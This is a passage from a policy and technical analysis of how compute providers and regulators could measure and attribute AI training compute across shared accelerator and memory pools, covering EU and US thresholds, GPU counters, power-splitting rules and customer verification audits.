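Erben and colleagues recommended a similar approach, which counts compute that directly updates a deployed model's parameters unless that compute meets clear criteria for exclusion. They expected the word "cumulative" to cause problems, because developers increasingly generate training data with other models and update their products so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a modified one.

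Most of the exclusions depend on why the developer did the work. A safety test and a run that generates training data can use the same model, kind of prompt and arithmetic. Even with perfect records of each chip's utilization, an operator would need information from the developer, or very detailed job records, to tell them apart.

### Why executed and required operations differ

Recomputation, the last row of the table, is different because it depends on how the software manages memory. During the forward pass, a model produces intermediate results called activations, which the backward pass needs. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so the software can discard them and calculate them again when the backward pass reaches them.

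Repeating the whole forward pass adds about two operations per parameter per token, so the hardware executes roughly 8*PD* operations instead of the required 6*PD*. A run that requires 10^25 FLOP therefore executes about 1.33 × 10^25. If only some of the activations are recomputed, the figure falls in between. The finished model is the same in every case, and the Commission lets developers leave the repeated work out of their compute totals.

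Whether the software recomputes activations depends largely on how much memory it has. A developer who can store activations in spare memory elsewhere may avoid some recomputation, if the connection is fast enough. Pooling memory could therefore reduce a training run's executed operations without changing its required operations.

For developers using the hardware-based formula, the result depends on whether their utilisation figure includes recomputation. Hardware FLOP utilisation includes it, while model FLOP utilisation leaves it out. With full recomputation, an accelerator at 60% on the hardware measure is at 45% on the model measure. The Commission's formula specifies only average "GPU utilisation", but because the Commission excludes recomputation, the model measure gives the better answer. An operator whose figures come from counters in the chips will normally have something closer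 to the hardware measure, and may overestimate a tenant's compute by up to a third.

It is less clear whether other repeated work counts. When a machine fails during training, the developer goes back to the last saved copy of the model and repeats the work done since then. The lost work did not contribute to the finished model, so the Commission's general rule seems to exclude it, but the annex does not list it as an example.

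### Number formats and the margin of error

The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. This keeps the rule simple but makes accelerator-hours a less reliable guide to the number of operations. Many accelerators can do arithmetic on 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as on 16-bit numbers. A developer who switches to 8-bit numbers can therefore reach the threshold in about half the accelerator-hours, even if the switch does not make the model more capable.

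The peak speed in the formula has to be the peak for the number format the job used, and utilisation has to be a share of that same peak. If B's accelerators could perform 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second in an 8-bit format, 20% utilisation of that higher peak would double B's executed operations for the month. An operator who knows B's hours but not its number format could misestimate B's operations by a factor of two.

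A developer's estimate must be accurate to within 30% of the figure reported, in the developer's best judgement, and the developer must document the method, assumptions and uncertainty. The Commission allows this margin because exact figures may be hard to obtain, for example before training has finished. The margin seems reasonable because neither formula is exact, but a wrong assumption about utilisation can be enough to exceed it. If a developer assumes 50% utilisation, as the Commission did in its examples, and the true figure is 30%, the estimate falls outside the margin.

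### Whether the rules have changed

The European Commission does not appear to have replaced its 2025 guidelines, although it has said it will review them when experience or technology makes that necessary. Its *General FAQ* gives the same thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to these thresholds among the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to 2026, but the Commission's document is dated 18 July 2025.

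The US states of California, New York and Illinois all define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). A recent executive order set up a voluntary federal scheme for frontier models but left the director of the National Security Agency to decide the amount of compute.

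The state laws count "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the EU's threshold mentions only floating-point operations. In *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, Heim (2024) urged the EU to write just "operations", so that the threshold would not depend on the type of arithmetic. Almost all training now uses floating-point numbers, but a developer who switched to integers could argue that the EU's wording did not cover their training.

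California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The definition has no formula, margin of error or list of exclusions like the Commission's. A developer near 10^26 operations would have to decide whether recomputation counts, and could reach a different answer from the Commission's.

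New York's RAISE Act briefly set a cost threshold as well as one for operations. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that an amendment in March 2026 replaced this definition with one like California's.

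The two conditions could give similar results on dedicated hardware. At the $1.80 an hour that Heim assumed for an H100, $100 million buys about 56 million hours, which supply almost exactly 10^26 FLOP at 50% utilisation. But the operator of a pool might sell idle time at a steep discount, or use it for its own training and record almost no cost. The same number of operations could therefore fall above or below a dollar threshold, so New York's change was an improvement for pooled hardware.

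### Counting the two tenants' compute

Suppose that all of tenant A's work goes into training one model, and for the moment treat B's work in the same way. The choice of quantity gives very different answers:

| Method of counting | Tenant A | Tenant B |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-hours | 3.6 million | 3.6 million |
| Peak capacity of those hours | 1.30 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.30 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Hours at the pool's average utilisation (40%) | 5.18 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.18 × 10^24 FLOP |
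| Executed operations (60% for A, 20% for B) | 7.78 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.59 × 10^24 FLOP |

Counting peak capacity puts both tenants above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while every other method puts both below it. Capacity is still useful as an upper limit, because a tenant whose peak capacity is below the threshold must be under it whatever the utilisation.

The formula needs each tenant's own utilisation, and preferably each job's. The pool's average utilisation is easier to calculate, because an operator can get it from totals without measuring each tenant. Using the average gives the correct total for the pool but misstates how it divides between the tenants. A's executed operations are 50% above the estimate and B's are 50% below it, so neither estimate is within the Commission's 30% margin.

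A's best estimate of executed operations is 7.78 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding 30% gives 1.01 × 10^25, just past the threshold. A therefore can't rule out that it already has a duty to notify, though its best estimate is below the threshold. A would be wise to seek a better estimate, especially since the count is cumulative. At the same rate, it would pass 10^25 FLOP after less than nine more days of training.

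A better estimate of the required operations could be much lower. If A's software recomputes all its activations, only three-quarters of the executed operations are required, or 5.83 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding 30% gives 7.6 × 10^24, well below the threshold. The operator's records of hours and utilisation would be the same with or without recomputation, so A would have to show how its training software was configured.

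### Training data made between user requests

B's figure needs a larger correction. If B only serves a finished model to customers, none of its 2.59 × 10^24 FLOP is training compute. But if B also fills idle time with rollouts, as ROSE does, and this raises its utilisation to 40%, half of the operations it executes help train a new model.

Under the Commission's rules, that half should count. Rollouts are synthetic data that B keeps private, so the developer must include the forward passes that generated them. In the annex's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. All 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten.

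The usual formula, 6*PD*, can miss most of this work. Suppose a model generates 100 samples of *T* tokens each and then trains on ten of them. Generation takes about 2*P* operations per token, or 200*PT* in total, and training takes 6*P* per token, or 60*PT*. Generation therefore accounts for 77% of the operations, and a developer who calculated only 6*PD* would report the remaining 23%.

For a model with 100 billion parameters, B's extra 2.59 × 10^24 FLOP would generate about 13 trillion tokens. Training once on the best tenth of them would take another 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That training might run on a separate group of accelerators, perhaps in another data centre, and an inspector who looked only at those machines would miss most of the compute.

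Some of B's work is harder to classify. The annex includes discarded data, but its reasoning about the 100 samples does not fit a rollout that ROSE cancels halfway and that contributes nothing. A developer may leave out the compute that trained a reward model. The annex has no specific rule for the compute the reward model uses to score rollouts, but the general rule suggests that this compute counts.

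The purpose of a computation can also change after it has run. Suppose B saves its customers' conversations and, six months later, trains a new model on the answers. Those answers are now private synthetic data, and on a literal reading the forward passes that produced them count towards the new model, even though B ran them to serve customers and would have done so anyway. If B published the answers as an open dataset before training on them, the exclusion for public data would apply. The executed operations are the same in all of these cases. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data, but the exclusion makes B's total depend on whether it publishes the answers.

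B could still produce a defensible figure if its serving software recorded, for every request, which model ran, how many tokens it read and wrote, and whether the request came from a customer or from the training system. Multiplying the number of tokens by 2*P* would then give the operations for each purpose, at least for a dense model and texts of moderate length. Without those records, B could not work out the split between service and training from its accelerator-hours and total operations, because many different splits would give the same totals.

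## Dividing a shared accelerator or memory pool among its users

An operator without such detailed logs still has its billing records, which are based on either what each tenant reserved or what it used. The two methods give the same result only if every tenant uses its whole reservation the entire time.

### Reserved and used hours

Amazon's SageMaker HyperPod lets several teams share a computing cluster. An administrator can give each team a quota, and a team that needs more can borrow other teams' idle hardware. According to AWS's *Usage reporting for cost attribution in SageMaker HyperPod*, a summary report lists each team's hours on GPUs, CPUs and Neuron Cores (the computing units of Amazon's AI chips), and separates hours within the quota from borrowed ones. In AWS's example, Team A has used 200 GPU-hours, 170 from its quota and 30 borrowed, and the administrator invoices it for all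 200. A more detailed report lists the hours of each task, including tasks that the scheduler interrupted. Because the reports also cover work started outside the quota system, teams can't easily avoid charges by bypassing it.

When tenants can borrow idle accelerators, each tenant's total depends on whether the operator counts reserved or used hours. Suppose tenant A reserves half of the 10,000-accelerator pool but leaves 500 accelerators idle for ten days, and tenant B borrows them. B uses 120,000 accelerator-hours from A's reservation. An operator that reports A's reservation and B's use counts those hours twice. HyperPod's method avoids this by assigning hours to the team that ran tasks, but it leaves idle quota out of every team's total.

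"Used" here means only that a task occupied the hardware, so A and B would still have identical totals. The reports also go back only 180 days unless the administrator chose a longer period during installation. A cumulative threshold can require older records, since a developer may resume training a model after a year.

### What the counters measure

To convert hours into operations, an operator needs measurements from the chip. Nvidia's data-centre tool for this is Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM). According to Nvidia's *Profiling*, DCGM reads hardware counters once a second by default and at most ten times a second.

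None of these counters gives the number of operations. Multiprocessor activity is the share of time in which a multiprocessor had work loaded, averaged over the chip, including time when that work was waiting for memory. Tensor activity is more useful because it is the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication in AI, were busy. Nvidia's definition covers both integer and floating-point work, though Schieffer and colleagues measured the two separately on an H100.

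Multiplying tensor activity by peak speed gives an estimate of operations, but the estimate can be too high. In Nvidia's sample output, a test program ran 16-bit matrix multiplications on an A100 at about 253 trillion FLOP per second while DCGM reported 93% tensor activity. The A100's peak is 312 trillion, so the estimate is 290 trillion, which is 15% too high. The chip may have been running below its maximum clock speed, which tensor activity does not reflect because it is a share of cycles.

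In another of Nvidia's examples, the same program ran on an A100 that MIG had divided into two instances of 42 multiprocessors each. Each instance performed about 108 trillion FLOP per second at 95% tensor activity. The full chip has 108 multiprocessors and a peak of 312 trillion, so each instance's peak was 42/108 of that, or 121 trillion. At 95% activity, the estimate is about 115 trillion, which is 7% too high. However, an A100 in MIG mode has 98 usable multiprocessors, and DCGM counts those 98 as the whole chip. An operator who used 42/98 would overestimate by 18%. All of these errors are within the European Commission's 30% margin, though a steady test load is easier to measure than a real job.

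MIG is the easiest of the three sharing methods to account for, because DCGM reports activity separately for each instance. Each figure is relative to the instance's own size, so the operator has to weight the figures by size to find the activity of the whole GPU. In Nvidia's example, both instances were 98.6% active, but together they had only 84 of the 98 multiprocessors, so the GPU as a whole was 84.5% active.

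Utilization readings may be wrong when a GPU is split into instances of different sizes. A user on Nvidia's forum wrote in *MIG Instances Utilization Calculation* that the weighted figures for the instances did not add up to the total for the GPU. Another user, in *DCGM_FI_PROF_SM_ACTIVE is showing a value higher than 100% for MIG devices*, reported the problem on an A100 with instances of 42 and 56 multiprocessors. These are only users' reports, but an operator could easily check its own readings by running Nvidia's test program on each combination of instances it sells.

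Use is harder to attribute under MPS and time-slicing, because DCGM's activity counters do not distinguish between programs. Nvidia's drivers have a separate accounting mode that keeps a record for each program. *nvmlAccountingStats_t* defines a program's "utilisation" as the percentage of its lifetime during which any work was running on the GPU. That work need not belong to the program, so two programs that take turns could each show nearly 100%. A user who tested the feature reported in *How nvmlReturmlDeviceGetAccountingStats figure out gpuUtilization* that other programs on the GPU affected the result a lot.

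Accounting mode also keeps records for only a limited number of programs, overwriting the oldest. It switches off whenever the driver unloads and, according to Nvidia's *Accounting Statistics*, can't be used on GPUs with MIG enabled. If several programs share one MIG instance, the operator has activity figures for the instance but not for each program.

| Measurement | Whole chip | Each MIG instance | Each program |
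|---|---|---|---|
| Multiprocessor and tensor activity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share of time with any work running | Yes, if MIG is off | No | In accounting mode, if MIG is off |
| Memory held | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power | Yes | No | No |

Time-sliced virtual GPUs are better covered than the table suggests, because Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2024) describes utilisation samples for each program running on them.

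Otherwise, an operator could combine DCGM's readings with a log of which program was using the chip at each moment. This should work for a system like Aegaeon, in which a model might run for three seconds at a time. It would not work well for ROSE, which can switch a GPU between customers and rollouts between two tokens, much faster than the counters can track. The operator would then have to rely on the serving software's token counts.

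DCGM's records can also have innocent gaps. Its counters conflict with the tools developers use to study a program in detail, so an operator has to pause DCGM while those tools run. The pause leaves a gap for every GPU that the same copy of DCGM monitors, normally all those in the server, even if the developer is studying only one.

### Instances with unequal shares of compute and memory

Even with perfect counters, the size of a tenant's share can depend on what the operator measures. *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* (Vamja, Ray and colleagues, 2025) lists the MIG instances available on an A100 with 80 GB of memory. One of them, 1g.20gb, gives its tenant one-seventh (14%) of the multiprocessors but two-eighths (25%) of the memory.

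For billing, it is reasonable to charge each tenant for a quarter of the chip. Each of these instances has one-seventh of the multiprocessors but a quarter of the memory, so four of them use up all the memory, and the operator can't rent out the remaining three-sevenths of the multiprocessors. If each tenant paid for only one-seventh of the chip, nobody would pay for those three-sevenths.

For a compute threshold, the share of multiprocessors is the right one to use because it limits how much arithmetic the tenant can do. A tenant that held such an instance on every accelerator in the example pool for the whole month would have a peak capacity of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the share of memory instead would give 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 75% too high.

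An operator should record how many multiprocessors and gigabytes each instance has, because published fractions can be as unreliable as the instances' names. For example, Nvidia's MIG user guide (2025) lists a 10 GB instance on a 40 GB A100 as having one-eighth of the memory instead of a quarter.

Some capacity is free but unusable because MIG allows each type of instance to start only at certain positions on the chip. Zambianco, Fasol and Doriguzzi-Corin (2025), in *An Online Fragmentation-Aware GPU Scheduler for Multi-Tenant MIG-based Clouds*, point out that one small instance in the second position prevents the operator from creating a four-sevenths instance, even if the rest of the chip is empty. Their scheduler is designed to avoid such placements, and under heavy load it scheduled about 10% more workloads on roughly the same number of GPUs. The blocked capacity should count as the operator's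 idle hardware, because the tenant did not choose its position.

### Dividing a chip's power

Power is the hardest of these quantities to divide, because the chip has no separate reading for each user. According to Nvidia's manual, the nvidia-smi tool reports power for the entire board. Vamja and colleagues, from IBM Research India and IIT Madras, tried to divide board power among MIG instances so that cloud companies could report each customer's emissions fairly.

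A power formula simple enough to run inside the GPU's driver would require easily available counters, a relationship between counters and power that is the same for all programs, and power that adds up when programs run side by side. Tests on V100 and A100 GPUs ruled out such a formula.

Researchers ran ten versions of a matrix multiplication program, from naive to highly optimised, on a V100 at a fixed clock speed. In the naive version, the 32-bit arithmetic units were active at most 5% of the time, yet the chip drew 60 to 120 watts. In the most optimised versions, the units were active up to 80% of the time, but the chip drew only about 200 watts. All ten versions perform the same task, so power is a poor guide to how much useful arithmetic a program is doing.

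One experiment tested whether the power draw of two programs adds up when they share a chip. It ran 32-bit and 64-bit calculations separately and then together, keeping the data on the chip to avoid interference from memory traffic. Together, the two drew much less power than the separate measurements predicted. The difference was smaller when both programs used the same kind of arithmetic unit. Power draw also depended on the type of chip, with one stress test drawing up to 500 watts on the A100 and at most 250 on the V100.

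They then tried statistical models that predict a GPU's power from its counters. The four methods ranged from linear regression to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The models did well on programs similar to those in their training data, but a linear regression trained on a language model and tested on matrix multiplication was often wrong by more than 90%. Training on all the programs together gave the lowest errors.

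Vamja and colleagues estimate the power of one MIG instance by scaling its counters to the whole chip and using a model to predict the power the chip would draw if only that instance were working. They subtract the chip's idle power to get the instance's active power, then add back a share of the idle power. In one test, two language models ran on instances of two-sevenths and three-sevenths of an A100. The two estimates added up to far more than the measured power, with an average error of about 40%.

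A final step forces the total to match. If *P*ₖ is the estimated active power of instance *k*, and *P* is the measured active power of the whole GPU, the instance is assigned

*P*ₖ / (sum of all the estimates) × *P*.

This eliminates the error in the total, but the division may still be wrong. Nobody can measure an instance's true power, so Vamja and colleagues instead tested whether the power assigned to an unchanged job stayed the same when its neighbours started or stopped. The general model did poorly. When the largest instance began work, the power assigned to another instance rose, although that instance's job had not changed.

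Vamja and colleagues got better results from a second kind of model, trained on data from the jobs actually running, with separate inputs for each instance's counters. In tests with two and three instances, the power it assigned to each one barely changed when its neighbours started or stopped. Training took under two seconds, but the model needs data from running jobs before it can produce figures, so it suits emissions reports better than live monitoring.

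No model can always pass the stability test. If two jobs draw less power together than the sum of what they draw separately, at least one must be assigned less when the other starts.

### Three ways to split 320 watts

Suppose tenants A and B share a chip. Above idle, A's job alone draws 200 watts, B's alone draws 150, and both together draw 320. Their separate figures add up to 350, so sharing saves 30 watts. The rules below differ in how they divide that saving between A and B.

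| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to what each draws alone | 183 W | 137 W |
| Order of arrival, A first | 200 W | 120 W |
| Order of arrival, B first | 170 W | 150 W |
| Shapley value | 185 W | 135 W |

The proportional rule multiplies the 320 watts by 200/350 for A and by 150/350 for B. This is Vamja and colleagues' final step, but with perfect estimates. It gives A 17 watts of the saving and B 13, on the assumption that the heavier user deserves more.

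Attribution by order of arrival charges the second tenant only for what it adds. The operator can measure this by reading the meter before and after that tenant starts, without knowing what it would draw alone. But the rule assumes that the first tenant would have been there anyway, and it gives the whole saving from sharing to the second. A tenant could therefore cut its bill by restarting its job after its neighbour's has started.

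A user's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across every possible order of arrival. A adds 200 watts if it comes first and 170 if it comes second, which averages 185. B adds 150 or 120, which averages 135. The rule assumes neither user has a better claim to being first, so with two users each gets half of the 30-watt saving.

The Shapley value requires far more data as the number of users grows. With seven instances, the operator needs to know the power drawn by each of 127 combinations of active users. No operator could run its customers' jobs in every combination, so it would have to use a model's predictions. In this example the proportional rule and the Shapley value differ by only about 2 watts, while the estimates that Vamja and colleagues started from were wrong by tens of watts. An operator would therefore gain more from improving its model than from adopting a fairer rule.

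Sharing may also appear to save power because the chip has slowed down. Schieffer and colleagues trained a language model on an H100 with a 700-watt power limit. One copy used 500 to 650 watts and ran at full speed. Seven copies on separate MIG instances reached the limit, and the chip repeatedly slowed down. The power is then lower than the sum of the separate figures partly because the chip is doing less work per second. Nvidia-smi shows how long the power limit has reduced the clock speed, so an operator can check for this before dividing the apparent saving among users.

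Whichever rule it chooses, an operator should not divide operations among users by their shares of power. Suppose A and B drew power in these proportions across the whole pool, with A still at 60% utilisation and B at 20%. Dividing the month's 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP by the Shapley shares would give A 6.0 × 10^24 and B 4.4 × 10^24. A actually performed 7.8 × 10^24 and B 2.6 × 10^24, so B's figure would be almost 70% too high.

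### Idle power and idle capacity

The 320 watts exclude the power that the chip draws when no job is running. For the A100, Vamja and colleagues put this at about 85 watts, compared with a maximum of 400 to 450. They divide it among the instances that are running jobs, in proportion to their size. A tenant with one-seventh of the chip is therefore assigned all 85 watts when no other tenant is running a job, but about 12 watts when tenants are using the other six-sevenths, even if its own job stays the same. Dividing by the size of the whole chip would keep the tenant's share at about 12 watts and leave the rest with the operator until it finds more customers.

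Vadari (2026) found in *The Model Parking Tax* that idle power has two parts, a base draw and an increase when a program connects to the GPU without giving it work. An H100 drew 72 watts with no program open. Connecting a program raised this to 122 watts because the chip increased its clock speed and kept it high. The increase was 26 watts on an A100 and 66 watts on an L40S. Filling up to 64 GB of the H100's memory changed its power by less than 1 watt, and loading a real language model had no more effect than loading empty data.

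The chip draws the 72 watts whenever it is switched on, so they belong to whoever reserved it, or to the operator if nobody did. The other 50 watts belong to the tenants with programs open, even if those programs are doing nothing. Vadari did not test several programs at once, but if a second program adds no power, the Shapley value and the proportional rule both assign two tenants 25 watts each, while order of arrival assigns all 50 to the first.

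Idle capacity performs no operations, so there is no work to attribute. In the example pool, A left about 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP of its reserved capacity unused, and B left 1.04 × 10^25. They pay for this capacity if billing is based on reservations. A training threshold should not include it, but a rule about how much computing power someone controls might, since A and B could have used it at any time. An operator should list idle capacity separately and state how much of it tenants had reserved.

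### Accounting for pooled memory

Operators can bill memory by the gigabyte-hour, meaning one gigabyte held for one hour. If user A holds 200 GB of a memory pool for 30 days and user B holds 600 GB for 10 days, each has used 144,000 gigabyte-hours.

No formula converts gigabyte-hours into FLOP, because a model can stay in memory for a month without processing a request. A charge for memory bills users for making that memory unavailable to others.

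The pool's management software identifies only the host using the memory. If the host runs programs for several tenants, the operator also needs the host's own records to attribute the memory to a tenant.

The Shapley value is one rule for dividing memory that several tenants share. Suppose A and B both read a single 26 GB copy of a model. Attributing 26 GB to each would give a total of 52 GB, twice what the device stores. The Shapley value assigns 13 GB to each. If B reads only 10 GB of the model, A and B split those 10 GB equally and A is assigned the other 16 GB, for a total of 21 GB for A and 5 GB for B. If B leaves, A's share rises to 26 GB even though A's own use hasn't changed.

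An operator might also want to know how much data each tenant moves. DCGM measures traffic on a GPU's PCIe and NVLink connections, but only as a total for each link, so it can't separate tenants who share one. PCIe readings may also miss the main flow of data on systems such as Grace Hopper, where the GPU and processor communicate over a faster link. MIG does not divide that link. Schieffer and colleagues found that even the smallest MIG instance, with an eighth of the GPU's memory, could use the link's full bandwidth in one direction, so an operator can't infer a tenant's share of the traffic from its share of the GPU.

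Even the amount of memory held can be misleading. When a server's operating system manages the GPU's memory, it typically does not release that memory when a program ends, according to Nvidia's manual. The operating system may also use the GPU's memory for other purposes when the server's own memory runs short. A tenant could therefore be charged for memory it is no longer using if the reading is taken at the wrong moment.

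There is a good case for reporting memory separately from operations. The training thresholds count only operations, so a combined score would raise the total of a tenant who only stored a lot of data. A separate memory figure could also help explain why one training run executed fewer operations than a similar one, if it had enough memory to avoid recomputation.

Memory use can also help test a claim about what a tenant was training. A model with 100 billion parameters takes 200 GB in a common 16-bit format, and training it requires several times more. A tenant that never held 200 GB in total is very unlikely to have trained that model. The check has to include pooled memory because the tenant could keep part of the training data or intermediate results there. An inspector who looked only at the accelerators would underestimate what the tenant could train.

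The main objection to recording memory use is confidentiality, since it can reveal the size of an unreleased model. Detailed logs would also be a burden, and none of the training thresholds requires them. Recording only each tenant's daily peak memory use would be a sensible compromise. An operator could give that one number to a regulator in confidence, and it is the most useful part of the record for judging how large a model could have been.

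## Which person or company the use belongs to

Once an operator has divided a month's use among its tenants, it has a total for each account, but several people or companies could count as the user behind an account.

Suppose an investment fund owns the accelerators in the example pool and leases them to the operator. A company in Singapore opened tenant A's account and uses it to train a model for a French start-up, which designed the model and will release it. A holding company in a third country owns the Singapore company and is therefore the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls an account holder. Different rules apply to each of these five parties.

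| Possible user | In the example | Rules and proposals aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Investment fund | US export controls on advanced chips |
| Operator | Company that runs the pool | US export controls, including a November 2026 rule on remote access |
| Account holder | Singapore company | Identity checks; proposed audits of compute per customer |
| Developer | French start-up | EU AI Act; laws in California, New York and Illinois |
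| Beneficial owner | Holding company | US export controls, which depend on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters |

US regulators have tried to separate some of these roles before. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a January 2025 export rule that covered cases where different companies own a data centre, guard it, own its chips, run its software security and use its compute. The government said it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, but the division of roles is still accurate. An operator that records only one "user" per job will be unable to answer some questions from regulators.

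### Checking who is behind an account

An operator can usually name the account holder from its own records. To find the beneficial owner, it needs a know-your-customer check, which banks use to establish whose money they are handling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a thorough version for chip exporters, and a compute provider could use much the same procedure. The exporter collects the customer's legal name, registration number and address, and the names of its parent companies, major shareholders, directors and executives. It then checks these details against government lists of restricted parties, preferably using commercial software that searches corporate filings.

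Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks as moderately effective, based on their judgement rather than tests. The software can miss an owner who is not in its database, and a check made before a sale does not show what happens afterwards. They also suggest comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business, which would flag a biology laboratory with unusually high compute use. They rate the effectiveness of this comparison as low, because a restricted company can set up or buy a front company whose business would explain the demand.

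A seller also has a commercial reason not to ask customers too many questions. US export guidance forbids "self-blinding", or deliberately avoiding information about a customer. Avellar and Grunewald propose having independent auditors confirm that sellers did their checks properly, but the US government does not yet have a scheme for accrediting such auditors.

### Compute providers as record keepers and verifiers

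Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers should take on much of this work, as banks and airlines already do in their own industries. Airlines, for example, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding when the rules require it. There are far fewer large compute providers than banks, and each serves many AI companies, so a regulator could oversee the AI industry through a handful of firms. Providers can also identify the few customers who use enough compute to matter and leave the rest alone.

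As a record keeper, a provider logs who used its hardware and how much. Governments could use these records to follow trends in AI development, connect accounts to real companies, and find out who was responsible after an accident. As a verifier, the provider tests what customers say. For example, if a developer reported training several small models instead of one large one, the provider would check whether the developer's pattern of use matched that report. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

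They apply the same duties to companies that run their own data centres. Otherwise a large technology firm could avoid those duties by calling its use internal, or by never listing itself as a customer.

The paper presents this as a conceptual model, not a finished policy. Providers can't verify the details of a job, such as the training data, without seeing the customer's code or data. In a pool, a provider could act as a verifier only if it also kept its scheduling logs.

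### A provisioning audit, step by step

Avellar and Grunewald turn the idea into a procedure, which they call a compute provisioning audit. They designed it for a possible future rule that would let foreign cloud companies buy US chips only if they limited how much compute they sold to certain customers.

1. The provider gathers its allocation logs and its billing or usage records for the period, and links each one to a customer's unique identifier. It adds readings of utilisation or power if it has them.
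2. It applies the same hardware-based formula as the European Commission to find the FLOP that each customer used.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and checks them against the accelerator-hours on the customer's bills.
4. Twice a year, it reports the total FLOP for each customer, with the supporting records, to accredited auditors or to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.

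The third step can reveal missing jobs. Suppose the operator billed tenant A for 3.6 million accelerator-hours but listed jobs that took only 3.3 million. At full speed, the other 300,000 hours could have supplied another 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP. The chips may also have been idle during those hours, since A pays for its reservation whether or not it uses them. Because the operator keeps both sets of records, the check is more likely to catch mistakes than deliberate falsification of both.

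If the provider can't measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald would let it multiply the billed hours by a default utilisation or estimate the work from power consumption. Like the pool's average utilisation, a default would wrongly give A and B identical totals. A regulator enforcing an upper limit might prefer a default of 60%, which is right for A but would triple B's figure. The power estimate is no better on a shared chip, because chips can draw the same wattage while doing very different amounts of arithmetic.

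A twice-yearly audit report may arrive months after a customer has crossed a threshold, so it can serve as a check on the developer's notification but not replace it. For a cumulative threshold, the reports would also need to carry totals forward from one period to the next.

Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the audit is fairly intrusive. They would limit it to customers who exceed a set number of GPU-hours in a quarter, in places where prohibited uses are most likely. They also say the audit would probably require providers to share information, because a customer could split its work among several of them. They model this sharing on the US arrangement under which banks exchange warning signs of fraud.

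### Privacy and commercial secrecy

Compute records, like records of memory use, can be commercially sensitive. They may show when a developer began a training run. This is a bigger concern when the compute provider also develops AI models or has an exclusive partnership with a company that does.

Heim and colleagues reply that providers already hold most of the relevant data, that it excludes customers' code and training data, and that regulators need it for only a few very large customers. A provider could give regulators total usage on request and release the details only for enforcement or legal proceedings. They add that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals much more strictly than companies.

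The point about existing records is persuasive as long as each provider keeps its own records. If providers exchanged them, each would learn how much its customers were buying elsewhere, and some of those customers are its competitors. A regulator could avoid much of this disclosure by collecting the totals itself and contacting a provider only when a customer's combined use passed a limit.

The argument from privacy law is weaker. A beneficial ownership check collects the names of directors, executives and shareholders, who are individuals with the usual rights over their data. Heim and colleagues accept that governments could misuse reporting powers and that some current proposals may be too broad.

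They also recognise that providers may object that they could lose customers. Foreign governments may hesitate to rent from a company that reports to Washington, and developers may move to countries with looser oversight. They answer that many countries would have to adopt the scheme together, but they have not worked out how.

### US law on remote access

Identifying the user has been most urgent in export controls, because a Chinese company can use a chip in Malaysia without possessing it. BIS long treated renting out computing power as a service, not an export. Cloud companies relied on this for nearly 20 years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

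The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over remote use. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

BIS has acted without the new law. It had already attached conditions on remote use to some export licences. For example, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register covers certain chips sold to China and requires the recipient to screen its users and keep out unauthorised ones. A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026, although BIS is still accepting comments on it. It covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced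 chips to a data centre that it knows will give such companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP).

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. If the example pool's accelerators reach 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, each has a TPP of

1,000 × 16 = 16,000,

and 750 of them reach the limit. That is only 7.5% of the pool. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that it would take 758 of Nvidia's H100s to exceed the limit, or five of its 72-GPU GB200 racks.

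The limit applies to the computing speed available to a company. A and B each hold 5,000 accelerators on average, or 80 million TPP, so either would be far above the limit if it had a Chinese parent, even though B's chips do a third as much work.

"Access" is harder to define when shares of a pool change. A tenant might use 500 accelerators on average but be able to draw on 2,000 when other customers need fewer. It would have access to 8 million TPP based on the average and 32 million based on the maximum. An operator could remove the ambiguity by using its scheduling software to cap the number of accelerators that all such tenants can hold at once.

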